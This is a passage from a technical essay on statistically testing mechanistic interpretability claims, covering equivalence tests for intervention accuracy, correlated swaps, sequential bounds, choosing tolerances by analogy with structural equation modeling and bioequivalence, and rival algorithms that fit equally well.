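
A network with a true accuracy of 0.90 would get at least 93 matches out of 100 about a fifth of the time, so the first result does not support the claim. It doesn't refute the claim either. Schuirmann points out that when a drug study fails an equivalence test, it has only failed to show equivalence, and a larger study might still show it.

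The third result rules out exact agreement, since the network failed on 70 swaps. It still supports the researcher's claim, which is only that the disagreement is below 10%.

Unlike in the chi-square test of exact fit, a small sample makes it harder to support the claim.

The number of swaps required depends mainly on how far the true accuracy is above the cutoff. These are approximate numbers for an 80% chance of passing a cutoff of 0.90 at the 5% level:

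| True accuracy | Swaps needed |
|---|---|
| 0.91 | 5,400 |
| 0.93 | 560 |
| 0.95 | 180 |
| 0.97 | 80 |

The calculation is simpler when every swap matches. Under the null hypothesis, the chance of $n$ matches in a row is at most $(1-t)^n$, and the researcher needs this bound to be 5% or less. That requires 29 matches without a failure for a cutoff of 0.90, 299 for 0.99, and 2,995 for 0.999.

However, even a network that exceeds the cutoff may fail a test of exactly 299 swaps. A network with a true accuracy of 0.995, for example, has only a 22% chance of getting through all 299 without a failure. Researchers can plan a larger test that allows a few failures, as long as they fix the number of swaps in advance. Allowing one failure requires 473 swaps.

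These calculations assume that the researcher tests a single alignment. If the researcher tests 12 layers on the same swaps and reports the best one, a simple correction is to divide the 5% error rate by 12, which raises the required number of swaps from 299 to 546. The correction is unnecessary if the researcher chooses the layer on a separate set of swaps, as Chang and colleagues do.

### Swaps that share inputs

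The formula also assumes that each swap is an independent trial. Researchers often break this assumption by using the same inputs in many swaps.

Suppose a researcher takes 100 base inputs, pairs each with 10 sources, and gets 930 matches in 1,000 swaps. This looks like the third row of the first table. But suppose the failures depend entirely on the base, so 93 bases match with all ten of their sources and seven match with none. Then running ten swaps per base gives no more information than running one. The evidence amounts to 93 matches in 100 trials, and the p-value is 0.21 instead of below 0.001.

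Most cases fall between these extremes. If each base appears in $m$ swaps, and the results for the same base have a correlation of $\rho$, then $n$ swaps are worth about

$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With ten swaps per base, a correlation of 0.2 reduces 1,000 swaps to about 357, and a score of 0.93 would still pass the test. A correlation of 0.5 reduces them to about 182, and the same score would fail.

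Reusing source examples across swaps causes the same problem. If a researcher runs all one million ordered pairs of 1,000 examples, as Geiger and colleagues did with BERT in 2021, each example takes part in 1,999 swaps. The effective number of independent trials could be closer to a thousand than to a million.

The easiest solution is to draw a new base and a new source for every swap. A test with 299 swaps of one variable then needs 598 different inputs, and each joint swap of two variables from separate sources needs three. The 100-object version of hierarchical equality has more than enough inputs for this.

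When inputs are scarce, the researcher can give each base its own set of sources and treat the average for each base as one observation. These averages can be fractions rather than just 0 or 1, so the binomial formula does not apply, but other bounds work for any values between 0 and 1.

If the bases have to share sources, the researcher can use a bootstrap that resamples inputs instead of swaps. Each repetition involves drawing a new set from the original inputs, with repeats allowed, and recomputing the score from the pairs those inputs form, leaving out any input paired with itself. After a few thousand repetitions, the 5th percentile of the scores is an approximate lower limit. This doesn't work if every swap matched, because every repetition also gives a score of 1.00.

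Prompts can also share a template. If 1,000 prompts come from five templates, using fresh names in each prompt is enough for a claim about those five templates, but a claim about templates in general rests on only five observations, no matter how many prompts use each one.

If the claim covers only a task small enough to test every case, such as hierarchical equality with three shapes, the researcher doesn't need to sample and can compare the score directly with the tolerance.

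### Bounds that allow repeated checking

Most researchers look at the score as they go instead of fixing the number of swaps in advance. If they check after every 100 swaps, up to 1,000, and stop as soon as the p-value falls below 0.05, a network with a true accuracy of exactly 0.90 will pass roughly 15% of the time instead of 5%.

Asiaee's Certified Interventional Fidelity produces an interval after every swap, with at least a 95% chance that all of these intervals contain the true value. The researcher can therefore check the results as often as they like and stop once the lower end of the interval passes the cutoff.

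Asiaee describes two ways to compute the intervals. The simpler one divides the 5% error rate among all possible stopping points, giving less to each later one:

$$\delta_n = \frac{6 \times 0.05}{\pi^2 n^2}, \qquad \text{margin after } n \text{ swaps} = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta_n)}{2n}}.$$

The values of $\delta_n$ add up to 0.05. After 1,000 swaps, the margin is about 0.095, compared with 0.043 for a researcher who looks only once. If the score stays at 0.93, the lower end of the interval would reach 0.90 after nearly 13,000 swaps.

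The other method is based on betting and usually needs far fewer swaps. For each possible true value $m$, imagine a gambler who starts with one dollar and bets on whether the next result will be above or below $m$. If $B_i$ is the result of swap $i$ (1 for a match and 0 for a mismatch) and $\lambda_i$ is the size of the bet, the gambler's money after $n$ swaps is

$$K_n(m) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \big(1 + \lambda_i (B_i - m)\big).$$

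The gambler must choose each bet before seeing the result. If $m$ is the true value, the game is fair, and the chance that the gambler ever reaches 20 dollars is at most 1 in 20. The method therefore rejects any value of $m$ for which the gambler has reached 20 dollars, and the remaining values form the interval.

For a cutoff of 0.90, the largest bet Asiaee allows is 0.5. Each match then multiplies the gambler's money by 1.05, and each mismatch multiplies it by 0.55, so it takes about 12 matches to recover from one mismatch. With no mismatches, the gambler needs at least 62 matches to reach 20 dollars. In Asiaee's experiment, where bets start at zero and grow, a perfect match took 64 swaps, compared with 889 for the simpler method. A researcher who fixed the number of swaps in advance would need only 29.

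The difference between the two methods matters more when a score is close to the tolerance. One of Asiaee's reduced digit networks matched the full network on 92.9% of mild swaps. The betting method certified that the match rate was above 90% after 1,813 swaps, while the simpler method still had not certified this after 10,000.

Asiaee also checked the guarantee in 500 simulated evaluations for each of several settings. In some settings, the simulated researcher checked the result after every ten swaps and stopped as soon as the interval excluded a chosen value. The intervals contained the true value at least as often as guaranteed.

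Researchers may also want to focus on swaps that seem likely to fail. This would normally bias the score, so Asiaee weights each result to correct for how often the sampler chooses that kind of swap. The correction works, but focused sampling didn't make certification faster. For a reduced digit network with a score of about 0.92, ordinary random sampling took a median of 1,217 swaps to certify a score above 0.90. A sampler that favoured units with strong connections to the next layer took 1,708, and one that favoured units involved in past failures took 3,800.

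### The GPT-2 results

Asiaee also applied the method to GPT-2 small's circuit for completing sentences with the right name, but used a different score from intervention accuracy. Asiaee ran the model on an altered prompt, restored a set of attention heads to their values on the original prompt, and measured how much of the model's preference for the right name came back, with 0 meaning none and 1 meaning all.

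| Heads restored | Average recovery | Samples to certify above 0.90 | Samples to certify above 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.964 | 110 | 840 |
| 7 | 0.959 | 118 | 1,545 |
| 9 | 0.970 | 104 | 413 |
| 13 | 0.972 | 102 | 357 |

These results come from the betting method. The simpler method needed 1,875 samples to certify the 13-head circuit above 0.90, and could not certify the 3-head circuit within the 2,000-sample limit.

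The experiment shows that about 100 samples can be enough for certification, but that a certificate may establish little. With a tolerance of 0.10, the 3-head part passes almost as quickly as the full circuit, so researchers cannot use the test to determine whether the other ten heads matter. Asiaee recommends comparing two explanations on the same samples and computing an interval for the difference between them, which is usually more precise than comparing two separate intervals.

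The score also caps recovery at 100%. The method requires a bounded score, but the cap hides cases in which restoring the heads pushes the model further than its ordinary response to the original prompt.

Asiaee states that certification can't show that the score is a good measure of the mechanism, and someone still has to choose the tolerance.

### When conventional cutoffs return as tolerances

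Researchers in structural equation modeling also use equivalence tests to check a model's fit against a tolerance. Beribisky (2023), in *Evaluating the Performance of Existing and Novel Equivalence Tests*, traces the idea to a 1996 test by MacCallum and colleagues. The test's null hypothesis is that the model fits badly, as measured by RMSEA, so a significant result supports the model.

In *Equivalence Testing and Its Applications*, Yuan (2018) explains a more general version, based on papers written with George Marcoulides, Peter Bentler and others in 2016 and 2017. The researcher sets a tolerable amount of misfit and claims the model is acceptable only if chi-square is surprisingly small for a model with that much misfit. Yuan also defines the T-size, the smallest tolerance at which the model would pass. Reporting the T-size lets readers apply their own tolerances.

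Yuan's example is a three-ability model of nine mental tests taken by 145 students. The model's chi-square is 28.1 with 23 degrees of freedom, which is not significant, and its RMSEA is 0.039, so it is a good model by the usual standards. But the 95% confidence interval for RMSEA runs from 0 to 0.090, so a sceptical reviewer could call it mediocre. The T-size for RMSEA is 0.083, which means the researcher can be 95% confident that the true RMSEA is no higher than that. The T-size for CFI is 0.931, compared with an ordinary CFI of 0.989.

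With 930 matches in 1,000 swaps, the lower limit on intervention accuracy is 0.915, so the smallest tolerance the data support is 0.085.

Researchers still have to decide whether 0.083 is tolerable. It exceeds the conventional RMSEA cutoff of 0.05 for close fit. Yuan considers that cutoff too strict for a T-size, which includes an allowance for sampling error, and so provides adjusted values. For this study, the adjusted cutoff is 0.091, so the model counts as a close fit. Peugh and Feldon (2020), in *How Well Does Your Structural Equation Model Fit Your Data?*, also warn against comparing a T-size with the conventional cutoffs and recommend the adjusted ones.

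The adjustment has a serious drawback because it cancels the demand for stronger evidence from small studies. Yuan and colleagues calculated the adjusted values as the T-size a study would have if its ordinary RMSEA were exactly 0.05. For a given sample size and number of degrees of freedom, a higher RMSEA always means a higher T-size. Checking whether the T-size is below 0.091 is therefore almost the same as checking whether the ordinary RMSEA is below the old cutoff of 0.05. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that any such values are arbitrary and offer them as an aid to communication.

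Methodologists also disagree about how well the tests perform. In 2020, Peugh and Feldon were cautiously optimistic. In 2024, in *The Answer is “No”*, they withdrew their support because simulations, including their own in *Equivalence Testing to Judge Model Fit* (2023), had found too many errors of both kinds in common conditions, such as samples of 300 or fewer, missing data and skewed data. In Beribisky's simulations, by contrast, the tests rarely accepted models with too much misfit and had considerable power to recognise good models in medium and large samples. *A Note on Comparing Equivalence Testing with Conventional Criteria* (2025) argues that recent calls to abandon the approach mostly reflect misunderstanding and poor implementation.

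Part of the disagreement may be about what counts as an error. An equivalence test on a small sample will often fail to support a good model, because there is too little data to rule out a bad one. The test should behave this way, though it is a drawback for a researcher who needs a verdict. Missing and skewed data are a more serious objection, because they can make the stated error rate wrong. Researchers who swap internal states in a network have much less reason to worry about either problem, since they can usually run more swaps and avoid missing data.

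### A fixed tolerance that works

Drug regulators do use a fixed tolerance. To win approval for a generic drug, a company usually gives both the generic and the original to volunteers at different times, and measures the total amount that reaches the blood and the peak concentration. For each measure, it calculates the ratio of the generic's average to the original's. The 90% confidence interval for this ratio has to lie entirely between 80% and 125%. (The upper limit is 125% because 1/0.80 = 1.25, so it makes no difference which drug is on top of the ratio.)

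Even so, a generic can't easily be 20% weaker than the original. If the interval extends a factor of 1.10 in each direction from the measured ratio, that ratio has to be between 88% and 114%. A company can widen this range only by running a more precise study.

The rule works because of several conditions that intervention accuracy mostly doesn't meet:

- Every study measures the same thing on the same scale. A 10% difference in blood concentration has the same meaning in two studies of the same drug, but a 10% failure rate on swaps depends on how the researcher chose the pairs and how severe the swaps were.
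- The measure has a known connection to what people care about. The generic contains the same active ingredient as the original, so similar blood levels should produce similar effects.
- Medical knowledge supports the limits. Schuirmann insists that experts in medicine and biopharmaceutics should set them, "not by the statistician!"
- The company can't choose the limits. The regulator sets them before the study and can reject the application.
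- There are exceptions. Regulators apply tighter limits to drugs such as the blood thinner warfarin, for which a small change in dose can be dangerous, and they allow wider limits for some drugs whose levels vary greatly within the same person.

Lakens doubts that psychology will develop general rules of this kind, and thinks they may not be desirable. The same is probably true of interpretability as a whole. A fixed tolerance could still work within one benchmark that specifies the inputs, swaps and scoring rule, especially if someone had measured how well its scores predict success in a practical task. A safety regulator could also set a tolerance for one kind of claim about one kind of system. But there would be no grounds for applying either tolerance to every network and algorithm.

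### Where a tolerance for a network can come from

The best way to set a tolerance is to consider how the claim will be used. Suppose engineers want to use the algorithm to predict how a network will respond to edits, instead of running a check each time. A check takes 5 minutes, and a wrong prediction takes 100 minutes to repair. Relying on the algorithm saves time only if it is wrong in fewer than 5% of cases, so the tolerance should be at most 0.05.

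Some uses need a much smaller tolerance. If the engineers chain ten predictions and want at least a 90% chance that all ten are right, each one has to be right about 99% of the time (assuming errors are independent), so the tolerance is about 0.01. The test should also use the kinds of inputs and edits the engineers expect, because a score on other swaps may not predict how often their predictions will be wrong.

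Researchers often want to know how a network works without having an immediate use for the answer. *Equivalence Testing for Psychological Research*, a tutorial for psychologists, describes several ways to choose the smallest effect worth caring about. When neither theory nor practice sets a limit, Lakens suggests using the smallest effect that researchers can reliably detect with their resources. With 100 people in each of two groups, for example, that gives a tolerance of about 0.41 standard deviations. This works badly for networks, because swaps take little compute. A researcher who can run a million swaps can detect a disagreement of a tiny fraction of 1%, but has no reason to think that such a small disagreement matters.

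The disagreement between retrained copies of the network offers a more natural scale. A researcher could train ten copies that differ only in their random starting weights, find the part of each copy that carries the variable, and run the same swaps on all of them. If two copies typically give the same output on 96% of swaps, researchers who treat the copies as interchangeable already ignore a 4% disagreement. It would be reasonable to allow the same disagreement between the algorithm and the network.

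However, copies may disagree because they have learned different algorithms. If half of them compare both pairs of objects and the other half memorise the first object, their low agreement would lead to a very lenient tolerance just when the claim is most doubtful. Researchers should therefore check that the copies fail in similar ways before using their agreement as a standard. This approach is also better suited to claims about what a training procedure usually produces than to claims about one particular network. Most research groups could not afford to retrain a large language model ten times, but they might be able to compare several fine-tuned versions.

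A third option is to require a share of the distance from the floor to the ceiling, where the ceiling is the score that a network known to implement the algorithm would get on the same test:

$$\text{cutoff} = \text{floor} + \text{share} \times (\text{ceiling} - \text{floor})$$

With a floor of 0.50, a ceiling of 0.97 and a required share of 90%, the cutoff is 0.923 and the tolerance is 0.077. If the floor is 0.80 instead, the cutoff rises to 0.953. Because the floor and ceiling are estimates, a cautious researcher would use the upper end of each confidence interval, which makes the cutoff stricter. If a rival algorithm scores above the cutoff on the same swaps, the cutoff is too low to distinguish between the two algorithms.

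The required share is still a convention, and researchers could come to apply 90% as automatically as they apply 0.95 for CFI. But requiring a share accounts for the difficulty of the test, so it is a reasonable choice when the claim has no specific use and retraining would take too much compute.

These methods can give different answers. Suppose the intended use requires a true accuracy above 0.99, but networks known to implement the algorithm score only 0.97. The researcher shouldn't relax the tolerance to 0.03 and recommend the algorithm for that use. A score of 0.97 could support the claim that the network implements the algorithm about as well as trained networks do, but engineers who need 0.99 would have to find a better alignment or keep running their checks.

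## Looking at where the failures fall

An equivalence test can show that a network and an algorithm disagree on fewer than 10% of swaps, but it doesn't show which ones. Scattered failures suggest noise, such as a slightly inaccurate alignment. If every swap fails on one kind of input, the network is probably using a different algorithm for those inputs.

Suppose a researcher runs swaps on all ordered pairs of 1,000 inputs in two networks, and both score 0.95. In the first, each swap has an independent 5% chance of failing. In the second, a swap fails exactly when the base is one of 50 particular inputs.

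| | Scattered failures | Concentrated failures |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention accuracy | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Failure rate of the worst base input | about 7% | 100% |
| Largest group of inputs with no failed swaps between them | about 70 | 950 |

In the price task from the Alpaca study, for example, the 50 inputs might be those where the amount equals one of the two prices. The researcher could then correct the algorithm by changing "above" to "at or above".

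### Grouping inputs by which swaps succeed

Failures can also depend on the combination of base and source, so that no single input fails every time. *Bucketing the Good Apples*, a May 2026 paper by Li Puyin, Jiyuan Tan and colleagues, describes a way to find such patterns:

1. Keep only the inputs that the network answers correctly, so that ordinary errors on the task don't count against the algorithm.
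2. Find an alignment for the variable under test.
3. Run swaps in both directions between every pair of inputs, and draw a graph in which each input is a point. A line joins two inputs if all the swaps between them match. Look for a large group in which at least 98% of the possible lines exist, remove it, and search the rest.
4. Train a classifier to predict which group a new input belongs to.

Finding the largest such group exactly would take too much computation, so the search starts from each of the ten best-connected inputs and keeps adding whichever input leaves the group most densely connected. The 98% limit keeps a few failures from breaking up a group, as they could with the 2021 method for BERT. But because the limit is a kind of average, a group of 100 could still include one input that fails with all the others.

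The first experiment used GPT-2 small, fine-tuned to evaluate a logical formula with 99.7% accuracy. The formula is true if $o_1$ and $o_2$ are both true, or if $o_3$ is true, where each $o$ compares two of the six input tokens. The researchers deliberately started with a crude hypothesis whose only variable was the final answer. At one position in layer 7, swaps for this variable matched about 78% of the time.

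The graph split into two groups, depending on whether $o_1$ and $o_2$ were both true. Swaps mostly succeeded within each group and often failed between them. We would expect this if that part of the network held only $o_3$. When $o_1$ and $o_2$ are not both true, the answer equals $o_3$, so swapping one has the same effect as swapping the other. If the three comparisons are independent and each is true half the time, swapping $o_3$ alone would match the crude hypothesis on 81% of pairs, close to the measured 78%.

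The researchers added a variable for "$o_1$ and $o_2$ are both true", repeated the procedure, and recovered the rest of the formula. A separate search also found $o_3$ at the same position in layer 7, which supports the diagnosis.

In the second experiment, Gemma 2 2B read ten sentences such as "John fills a cup with beer" and answered a question about who filled one of the containers. The hypothesis was that the model stores the position of the relevant sentence and then looks up the name there. Among 512 prompts, only 24% of the possible lines existed. The group on which the hypothesis held was mostly questions about the first three sentences or the last one. Earlier researchers had found the same pattern by scoring each position separately.

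On new prompts, the rule "first three or last" selected a group with an intervention accuracy of 90%. A classifier that used features of the network's internal state selected a group with 98%. The simple rule may still be more useful, because anyone can apply it by reading the prompt.

The third experiment tested whether an alignment in Llama 3.1 8B isolated the language spoken in a city. Intervention accuracy on held-out data was only 14.3% overall, but about 98% for the groups formed by English-speaking and Spanish-speaking cities.

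That 98% is weak evidence. If the base and source are both English-speaking cities, the algorithm predicts "English" with or without the swap, so a swap with no effect would match too. The logic task has the same problem when $o_1$ and $o_2$ are both true, because the answer is then always true. Selecting inputs for successful swaps favours groups in which the algorithm predicts no change, so researchers should recompute the floor within each group. The Gemma result is much stronger evidence. If the questions cover the four positions equally, a swap with no effect would match on only about 25% of pairs.

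The experiments mostly tested one variable at a time, and the paper warns that large groups may be hard to find for more complex algorithms. If three variables each matched on 95% of swaps and their failures were independent, only 74% of the possible lines would remain.

### Different algorithms for different inputs

Pîslar and colleagues let the hypothesis vary between inputs. In their version of GPT-2 small that adds three numbers, the early layers store the numbers separately, and by layer 11 only the total is left. The hypotheses may match only partially in the layers between because, by layer 7, the network has added two of the numbers for some inputs but not others.

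They therefore combine several algorithms into one model that assigns each input to one of them. Inputs that fit none of the algorithms go to a trivial algorithm whose only intermediate variable is the final answer. Assigning every input to the trivial algorithm would give a perfect score but explain nothing, so the paper reports both faithfulness (intervention accuracy) and strength (the share of inputs assigned to a non-trivial algorithm).

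To build a combined model, the researchers choose a minimum faithfulness. For each algorithm, they score every pair of inputs 0, 0.5 or 1, depending on whether the swap matches in neither direction, one or both. They then build a group for each algorithm, starting with the inputs that match most often and stopping before the average score falls below the minimum. They assign the largest group to its algorithm and repeat the process with the remaining inputs.

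In the logic task with 64 inputs, one algorithm stores only whether the first variable has a negation in front of it. Another stores that variable's value after applying every negation that affects it. With a required faithfulness of 1.00, each covers less than half the inputs, but together they cover 88%. Lowering the requirement increases coverage.

These percentages have three limitations. With a minimum of 0.90, a group of 100 inputs can include five that fail every swap, because 4,465 of the 4,950 pairs would still match. The score also leaves out swaps between inputs assigned to different algorithms, which are about half of all swaps if two algorithms each get half of the inputs. Finally, strength doesn't depend on how much of the computation an algorithm specifies, so one that only stores the first number counts as much as one that adds the first two.

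Coverage also tends to rise as researchers add candidate algorithms, even if the new ones fit some inputs only by chance. Pîslar and colleagues chose the groups and measured coverage on the same swaps. Because they tested all 64 inputs, the 88% figure (56 inputs) accurately describes that network under those alignments. But a list of 56 inputs explains little unless they have something in common. Training a second network in the same way from different starting weights could show whether the grouping reflects how GPT-2 usually learns the task.

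### Local misfit in structural equation models

The usual fit indices can hide a concentrated error too. For instance, SRMR can be almost the same whether the observed and implied correlations differ slightly in many places or greatly in one. Looking at the individual differences, called residuals, distinguishes the two cases.

The problem gets worse in large models. Meyer (2025), in *Characterizing Unsystematic Dispersion of Misfit in Structural Equation Models*, compares two models that fit closely by RMSEA in a sample of 401 people. Correcting any single error could lower chi-square by at most 9 in the model with 10 degrees of freedom, but by nearly 200 in the model with 120, a drop that would indicate a serious flaw. The editorial *Why Psychological Assessment Needs to Start Worrying About Model Fit* therefore advises researchers to look for local errors however good the overall indices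 are.

In *Testing Structural Equation Models or Detection of Misspecifications?*, Saris, Satorra and van der Veld propose checking each relationship that the model leaves out. They use two statistics that standard software provides. The modification index estimates how far chi-square would fall if the model included the relationship, and the expected parameter change (EPC) estimates how strong the relationship would be. Together they give the standard error of the estimate,

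$$\sigma = \frac{\mathrm{EPC}}{\sqrt{\text{modification index}}},$$

from which researchers can calculate the test's power, its chance of detecting an error large enough to matter. They suggest that a missing correlation or direct effect of 0.1 is large enough.

| Modification index | Low power | High power |
|---|---|---|
| Significant | The model has an error | Check whether the EPC is large enough to matter |
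| Not significant | Undecided | No important error |

For example, suppose the true value of a missing correlation is 0.20, but the sample estimate is 0.10 with a standard error of 0.112. The result isn't significant, and many researchers would conclude that the model is fine. But the test would detect a correlation of 0.10 only about 15% of the time, so the result leaves the question undecided.

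Saris, Satorra and van der Veld also applied the method to a model of 383 Dutch pupils' school careers. The original model had a chi-square of 161 with 9 degrees of freedom, and they found several errors in it. After they revised the model, chi-square was 3.9 with 5 degrees of freedom and RMSEA was zero. They still did not call the whole model acceptable, because the test had too little power to check some of the relationships the model left out.

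Interpretability researchers could apply the same four verdicts to each kind of input. If all 20 swaps on one kind match, the result is still undecided at a tolerance of 0.10, because meeting that tolerance takes at least 29 matches in a row.

Meyer adds a test of whether misfit is unusually concentrated. If misfit is spread evenly over a model with 40 degrees of freedom, freeing one restriction should remove about 1/40 of the chi-square on average, and more than about 9.5% only one time in twenty. Lowering chi-square from 60 to 40 by freeing one restriction would remove a third of the misfit, which is strong evidence of a local problem. But the calculation is valid only if the researcher chose the restriction beforehand, because the largest drop among many candidates will often look extreme by chance.

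### Patching a model until it fits

A researcher can also easily use modification indices to improve a model's fit without improving the model, by adding the relationship with the largest index, refitting, and repeating until every fit index passes its cutoff. Meyer warns that this can exploit chance features of the sample, and that many such changes don't correct a meaningful error. According to Cribbie (2000), data-driven changes provide no substantive evidence that a model is valid, and the risk of wrong decisions depends on how many changes researchers make.

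The statistics may not identify a unique correction. In the example from Saris, Satorra and van der Veld where an unmeasured cause makes $y_1$ appear to affect $y_2$, researchers can make the model fit perfectly by adding either the missing correlation or another direct effect, although the direct effect would be the wrong correction. They have to choose between the two on theoretical grounds.

Goretzko and colleagues still think more researchers should use modification indices, because many published models fit badly and only 19.1% of the studies they reviewed reported using the indices. They also say researchers should always test the revised model on new data. That seems right for networks too, because *Bucketing the Good Apples* also uses failures to revise an algorithm, and a revision that fits the old failures may not predict new ones.

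### When narrowing a claim is honest

Researchers can restrict the claim to the inputs where it holds instead of revising the algorithm, and this is often an improvement. "Gemma finds the name by position when the question is about one of the first three sentences or the last of ten" is less impressive than the original hypothesis but more accurate. The restriction is honest as long as it is part of the main claim and readers can see how much it excludes. If questions are spread evenly across the ten positions, the restricted claim covers only 40% of them.

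Some group of inputs will nearly always look good by chance. Suppose a researcher divides 1,000 swaps into 20 kinds of input, with 50 swaps of each kind, and the true accuracy is 0.93 for every kind. There is a 42% chance that at least one kind will match on all 50 swaps, and the worst kind will typically score about 0.86. The researcher could conclude that the algorithm holds for the best kind and fails for the worst, although their true accuracy is the same.

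To catch the mistake, the researcher has to draw new inputs, because running the same swaps again will give the same outputs. This requires a rule for deciding which new inputs belong to the group before running any swaps on them. The rule can be a description, such as "questions about the first three sentences", or a trained classifier that the researcher stops adjusting before the test. It can't be "inputs on which the swaps matched", because applying that rule requires the swap results. In the example with 20 kinds, the kind that scored 50 out of 50 would do so again on new inputs only about 3% of the time.

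A restriction needs this extra step if the failures suggested it, but not if the researcher chose it beforehand for another reason, such as testing only two-digit numbers because the network can't add longer ones. If the narrower claim also fails and the researcher narrows it again, the next test needs another set of new inputs. Even with new inputs each time, if each test has a 5% chance of passing a false claim, five attempts have up to a 23% chance of passing at least one, so readers need to know how many attempts there were.

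Researchers should also publish the score for the inputs they excluded. A claim that covers 95% of inputs may be enough for someone who wants to know how a network usually solves a task. It would be much less useful to a safety team if the other 5% were the unusual requests they were worried about.

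## Ruling out other algorithms that score as well

Even if an algorithm passes its threshold and the failures look random, another algorithm may describe the network just as well. Suppose algorithms A and B both solve a task and predict the same output on 90% of the tested swaps. For example, A might check whether an amount is above a price, and B whether the amount is at or above the price, with one swap in ten depending on a tie. A network that implements B exactly then scores 0.90 against A. A threshold for A is therefore useful only if it is higher than A's rate of agreement with every other candidate algorithm.

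A threshold slightly above that agreement can still let the wrong algorithm through. Suppose a researcher runs 1,000 swaps with yes-or-no answers, and the algorithms disagree on 100 of them. A score of 0.93 against A could come about in several ways:

| Matches on the 900 agreed swaps | Disputed swaps that match A | Disputed swaps that match B | Score against A | Score against B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
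| 840 | 90 | 10 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| 870 | 60 | 40 | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| 900 | 30 | 70 | 0.93 | 0.97 |

In the last row, A scores above 0.90, but B is the better description. On every disputed swap, the network fails to match at least one of the algorithms. If $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the two scores and $d$ is the share of disputed swaps, then

$$(1 - s_A) + (1 - s_B) \ge d.$$

So a score above $1 - d/2$, which is 0.95 here, guarantees that A matches the network better than B does. With a lower score, the researcher has to score B as well.

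Only the disputed swaps, where A and B predict different outputs, can provide evidence for one algorithm over the other. The researcher can work out both predictions without running the network, so it is easy to find more of these swaps to test. Suppose the network implements B but departs from it on 10% of disputed swaps. The chance that its output matches A's prediction on more than half of 20 independent disputed swaps is below one in a million. If the network matches each algorithm on about half of the disputed swaps, it probably implements neither.

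This calculation assumes that A and B make predictions about the same swaps. If A and B have different variables, the researcher can build a network that implements B and run the planned test for A on it. In the hierarchical equality task, a rival network might compute whether $x_1$ equals $x_2$ but carry $x_3$ and $x_4$ forward unchanged. Swapping $x_3$ and $x_4$ together has the same effect as swapping $Y_2$, so this network can score 1.00 on both variables without computing $Y_2$ at that point. No accuracy threshold excludes it, but swapping $x_3$ alone would show that it carries the inputs separately. Geiger and colleagues used a similar test when they found that BERT stored two words rather than a judgment about entailment.

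### Models that no dataset can separate

In structural equation modeling, rival models can agree on every possible test of fit. Suppose a psychologist measures stress, poor sleep and low mood, and believes that stress harms sleep, which then harms mood. If stress and sleep correlate at 0.6, and sleep and mood at 0.5, this model implies that stress and mood correlate at 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30. Two other causal structures imply the same correlation:

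| Causal structure | Implied correlation of stress and mood | What changes if someone alters sleep |
|---|---|---|
| stress → sleep → mood | 0.30 | mood |
| stress ← sleep → mood | 0.30 | stress and mood |
| stress ← sleep ← mood | 0.30 | stress |

If the observed correlation is 0.45, all three models fit equally badly. More observational data won't separate them, but an experiment on sleep would. Chen and Pearl (2015), in *Graphical Tools for Linear Structural Equation Modeling*, explain that an intervention replaces a variable's equation with a fixed value, which cuts the variable off from its usual causes. Any remaining link between sleep and mood must then come from sleep's effect on mood.

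The coefficients of equivalent models can differ greatly. *Revisiting Equivalent Structural Models Through the Mediation Models' Markov Equivalence Class* (Cintron and Thoemmes, 2026) gives an example in which $X$ affects $Y$ both directly and through $M$. The correlations are 0.10 between $X$ and $M$, 0.47 between $M$ and $Y$, and 0.74 between $X$ and $Y$. In the true model, the effect through $M$ is 0.10 × 0.40 = 0.04. Reversing the arrow between $M$ and $Y$ leaves the fit unchanged, but the indirect effect, now of $X$ on $M$ through $Y$, is 0.65. Reviewers sometimes ask researchers to reverse an arrow and keep whichever model has the significant indirect effect, which could easily favour the wrong model here. There are six equivalent models without hidden causes. If hidden causes are allowed, there are 25 whose coefficients can be estimated.

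In *The Problem of Equivalent Models in Applications of Covariance Structure Analysis*, MacCallum, Wegener and colleagues (1993) examined 53 published applications and found that equivalent models were routine and often numerous, but researchers almost never mentioned them. In three applications they studied closely, some of the equivalent models offered meaningful alternative explanations of the data. Hayduk calls such models "fit-equivalent but causally-different".

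Models can also fit about equally well without being equivalent. Tomarken and Waller (2003), in *Potential Problems With "Well Fitting" Models*, list such alternatives as a separate reason for caution. *Reflective, formative, hybrid, and composite measurement models in social science research* points out that psychologists may not have enough data to tell near-equivalent models apart. Interpretability researchers can usually tell apart two algorithms that agree on 90% of swaps, provided they have thought of both.

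In *Testing Model Nesting and Equivalence*, Bentler and Satorra (2010) propose fitting one model and checking whether another can reproduce the covariances it implies. Researchers can apply the same idea to algorithms by running the test for algorithm A on a network built to implement algorithm B.

### Counting the explanations of a tiny network

Interventions remove much, but not all, of this ambiguity. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Maxime Méloux and colleagues studied networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example has two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. It computes exclusive or (XOR), which is true when exactly one input is true.

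They first looked for circuits by deleting every possible combination of neurons and connections, and found 85 circuits that still computed XOR perfectly. For each one, they listed the logic gates that each neuron could be computing, given its activations. There were about 536 consistent interpretations per circuit, or about 45,500 in total.

They also worked in the other direction, starting from algorithms. They tested two of the 56 formulas for XOR that use AND, OR and NOT and have at most three levels, looking for neurons in the example network that could carry each formula's intermediate values. Both formulas reached an intervention accuracy of 1.00, through a total of 159 different alignments.

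For another network of the same size, they tested all 56 formulas, and four had perfect alignments. These four amount to one basic method with an optional extra step. One is "A or B, and not both". Another is the same formula with each intermediate value negated, and swapping a value has the same effect as swapping its negation. The other two are also negated versions of each other, and they only add a redundant check that at least one input is true.

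The number of perfect alignments grew quickly with the size of the network. The median was 8 with two neurons in each hidden layer and 3,700 with five (leaving out networks with none). Fewer than 2% of the trained networks had exactly one. Networks trained to compute several logic gates at once had fewer explanations, possibly because they had less spare capacity. The researchers also found 3,209 working circuits in just the last few layers of a larger network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones.

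Méloux and colleagues conclude that the usual criteria don't guarantee a unique explanation, even when the scores are perfect. Choosing the simplest explanation didn't narrow the options to one either. This is convincing for the networks they tested, but their tasks offer few chances to tell rival algorithms apart. Two true-or-false inputs have only four combinations, which make 16 pairs of base and source, apart from a little added noise. Larger tasks allow more demanding tests. In the Alpaca study, for example, four algorithms that all solve the price task scored between 0.70 and 0.90. But a larger network also has more places where an algorithm could appear to fit. Méloux and colleagues seem right that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger networks should show why.

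All of this assumes a restricted alignment map, since an unrestricted one can make every algorithm for the task score 1.00.

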